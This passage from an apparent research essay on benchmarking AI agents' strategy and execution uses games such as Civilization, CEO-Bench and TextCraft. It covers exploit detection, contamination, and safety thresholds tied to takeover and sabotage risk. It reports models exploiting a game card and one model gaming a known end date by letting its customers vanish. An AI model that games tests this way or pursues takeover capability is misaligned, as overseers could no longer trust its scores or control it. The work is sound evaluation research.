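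The saving comes with a bias, because an estimator learns from past games what a winning position looks like and so tends to undervalue a good plan that doesn't resemble earlier winners' plans. Chen and colleagues checked how well their Civilization V estimators carried over between games with language models and games without them. The chosen estimator ranked an eventual winner above an eventual loser 84.4 per cent of the time, down from 86.5 per cent. The drop is small, but both kinds of game had the same tactical layer, so an unfamiliar style of play might cause a larger one. Testers should therefore freeze the estimator before the games begin, and go by the final results where the two clearly disagree.

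Measures of individual moves can help to score execution. *OptiArena* (2026) uses them in games where even a competent program never beats the reference opponent, so win rates can't distinguish it from a weak one. In Connect 4, which computers have solved, it measures the share of moves that are optimal. It sets the measure for each game in advance, so that nobody can later pick one that favours a particular model. Such measures are of little use for judging strategy, because nobody knows the optimal moves in a new market.

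Two other ways to reduce testing are fairly safe. Shadarevian and colleagues had each pair of models play the same deal twice, swapping seats, so that a lucky hand helped both. *BotzoneBench* (2026) rates models against fixed programs of graded strength instead of against one another. If 40 models all play each other, there are 780 pairings, but with five fixed opponents there are only 200, and each new model adds five. However, a model may exploit a weakness in one of the fixed programs and get a higher rating than it deserves.

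### Aims, delays and surprises

Testers who let agents choose among aims still have to set the final goal, or no result would count as better than another. The agent can decide everything below that level. For example, the board of a simulated charity might want to prevent as many deaths as possible in a region over ten years, and the agent would decide whether to fund clinics, clean water or roads. Testers would score that choice by how far its programme fell short of the best one, with the same executor carrying out both. Civilization V also offers a choice of victories, but the game reports progress towards each. At the charity, the agent would have to decide which signs of progress to trust, which Mythos 5 did badly on METR's open-ended research task.

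A test of how agents handle delayed results should vary the delay and keep the rest of the task the same. An investment might pay off after five turns in one version, 20 in another and 80 in a third, with the benefit adjusted so that the investment is equally worthwhile in each. An agent that invests only in the five-turn version can evidently carry out an investment but neglects distant benefits. Some commitments should also be expensive to leave, like a three-year lease, because an agent that can reverse everything next week risks little by choosing badly.

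A known end date distorts long-term decisions. In its best CEO-Bench run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million, the second-best result among the 16 models in that version of the study. Testers could hide the end date or count the value of the remaining customers in the final score.

Tests that change the game without telling the agent need a control group. All runs would start from the same saved position. Half would continue as before, and in the other half something would change, such as a rival starting to spread its culture twice as fast. Testers could then measure how long the agent takes to look at the relevant information and to change its plan, and how much worse it does than an agent that knows about the change. Without the unchanged runs, an agent that keeps switching plans, as the rule-based strategist in Civilization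 V did, would appear to be adapting to the change.

The change must also alter which plan is best, or an agent would be right to ignore it. CEO-Bench's fixed script may have done so well because the market's constant changes didn't alter which plan was best.

### Judging decisions, exploits and missing information

Outcomes alone are a poor guide to the quality of decisions. In the version of the CEO-Bench paper with 16 models, Chen and colleagues report best runs of only $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $33,000 for GPT-5.5, and no model beats a simple script. In the other version, both models made more than $20 million, and at least one model beats the script. The script earned the same amount in both versions, so the market had probably not changed, though the harness or the instructions may have.

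A fairer method is to save the position before each major decision and record what the agent knew and could have looked up. A program then generates, say, 200 continuations that fit this information, and a fixed executor carries out each possible plan in all of them. If the agent's plan did best in 160 and the actual run was one of the other 40, the agent was unlucky. But if the plan led to bankruptcy in those 40 and a slightly less profitable plan would have avoided it every time, the agent took a poor risk. Testers should report both the plan's average result and its largest regret, meaning the furthest it fell short of the best plan in any continuation, because people can reasonably disagree about which matters more.

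A mechanical search is a good way to start looking for exploits. *TextCraft* (2026) is a strategy game that models play by sending written orders. Its designers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 review the 270 games of the three best models and write scripts to compare orders with the recorded state of the game. The reviewers found no broken rules, and none of the 19,925 attack orders targeted anything outside the model's vision. These findings don't rest on a model's opinion, because the scripts checked the orders against the game record.

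Scripts like these would have missed the card in Earthborne Rangers, because playing it broke no rule. To find such tricks, testers can look for a sudden jump in scores, or for a single choice that nearly all the best runs share, then remove the suspected trick and run the test again. Epoch AI now plans to test each new model with and without the card. This is better than only banning the card, because a model still gets credit for discovering it, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the discovery contributed.

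Testers can supply missing information to find out whether its absence caused a failure. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs, sometimes with a description of the program's strategy and sometimes without. On five games that they could solve exactly, they scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. With the description, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.81 to about 1, so it could make full use of the information. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 with or without the description, so its problem was evidently in using the information.

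In Civilization VI, the same query in the same position always returns the same text, so testers can tell from the log whether information was available and whether the agent asked for it. Harnesses also differ in what they let a model do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs on unfamiliar puzzle environments, both in the standard set-up and in a harness where the model could run its own code. The testers also counted the actions Astra needed to finish each level, and it needed fewer than people did. Any strategy test should include a count like this, because an agent that needs little experience is more useful when a decision comes only once.

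### From scores to safety thresholds

Two separate scores would allow developers to match safeguards to threats. The rules proposed here come from no developer's framework.

When a person can supply the plan, as in most misuse, either tactical skill or strategic judgment should be enough to require stronger safeguards. Even a model that only plans well could help a criminal who has skilled accomplices. The same rule suits sabotage by an AI with trusted access. A rule that requires both abilities makes sense only for harm by an AI acting alone over a long period, such as a takeover.

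Both rules should use the upper end of the error range, plus a margin for the next release:

upper end of the range + margin ≥ danger level

Suppose the danger level is 70 for each ability and the margin is 12, the largest gain between earlier releases. A model scores 75 for execution, with a range of 70 to 80, and 45 for strategy, with a range of 35 to 55 (again, the figures are invented). The model needs stronger safeguards under the either-ability rule because of its execution score alone. It does not need them under the both-abilities rule, because the top of its strategy range plus the margin is 55 + 12, or 67, which is below the danger level. If fewer test runs had widened that range to 30 to 60, the total would be 72 and the safeguards would apply. The rule thus gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because more uncertainty makes the safeguards more likely to apply.

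No margin stays large enough for long. A margin based on earlier gains would have been far too small for the jump that Ou and Chen found in Slay the Spire, so the margin cannot replace a full test of each new model.

The hardest part is setting the threshold at which a strategy score counts as dangerous. No study has linked a strategy score to the ability to carry out a takeover, so the first thresholds would be guesses. The score that skilled people reach on the same test is a reasonable place to start. Great skill at execution might make up for a strategy score just below the threshold, so developers should set a separate limit on what the whole system achieves when it works alone.

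### Four objections

The most fundamental objection is that nobody can simulate deep uncertainty, because whoever writes a simulator knows its rules and chooses its probabilities. A model might also do well by learning to guess what test designers tend to write, without being able to handle a situation that nobody designed.

The test depends on what the agent knows, and the test author's knowledge doesn't help the agent. Several teams could independently write worlds with hidden rules, and a program could combine those rules in ways that none of the teams has examined. Testers can also simulate disagreement about values by having several parties score the same outcome differently.

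Authors also know their own rules less well than the objection assumes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is a correction by researchers who found that the payoffs they had stated for a bluffing game differed from those in their program. Under the program's payoffs, a player in the relevant position should bluff two-thirds of the time, not 34 per cent, so they withdrew their claim that models came within 4 per cent of the target. Shadarevian and colleagues found that 12 of their generated rulebooks misstated when players pay a hidden cost. But such mistakes only make a test inaccurate, because the program still has exact rules that anyone can find by reading the code.

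The objection is therefore partly right. A simulation can show whether an agent keeps its options open, looks for signs that it is wrong and avoids ruin when its forecasts fail, but not whether it would think of something that no designer had imagined. Testing for that requires real ventures, where results come slowly and there are too few cases for firm conclusions.

Graders may also share the models' blind spots. Shadarevian and colleagues had four judges from three model families score the same reasoning, and their main findings held with all four. But they also found that models of similar ability give the same answer to identical prompts more often than models from the same company do, so choosing graders from different companies doesn't make them independent. Testers should score by calculation wherever they can and have people score a sample of the rest. They can also slip in plans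 with known flaws and count how many the graders catch.

Published tests can also become training material. *Cards Against Contamination* (AlRashed, Wang and Orabona) cites studies that found 25 to 50 per cent of evaluation datasets in training text. The paper introduces a new trading card game in response, but models can learn about that game too once people write about it. A program that generates games stays useful for longer, because testers can publish the program and keep the particular games secret. Developers could still train models on thousands of games from the same generator, which would turn the test into a "kind" learning environment, so some of the hidden tests should come from a different generator.

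Finally, the cost may exceed the value. The crossed test and the human players described above would together cost about $95,000, before staff time, and testing a second harness would nearly double the cost of the games. A leading developer can easily afford that, but most university groups cannot. It is also uncertain how much the extra score would add. After a correction for general ability, the strategy ratings of Shadarevian and colleagues correlated at 0.90 with results in new games, but the comparison covered only ten models, and the range was 0.34 to 1.

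Testers can avoid unnecessary strategy tests by asking whether the result could change a decision. If a model's execution score already requires the strictest safeguards against misuse, and those safeguards would also contain the model if it acted alone, a strategy test cannot change what the developer should do. The test is worth running when a developer wants to argue that a capable model is safe to run without supervision because it plans badly, or when a model that executes poorly might still give dangerous advice.
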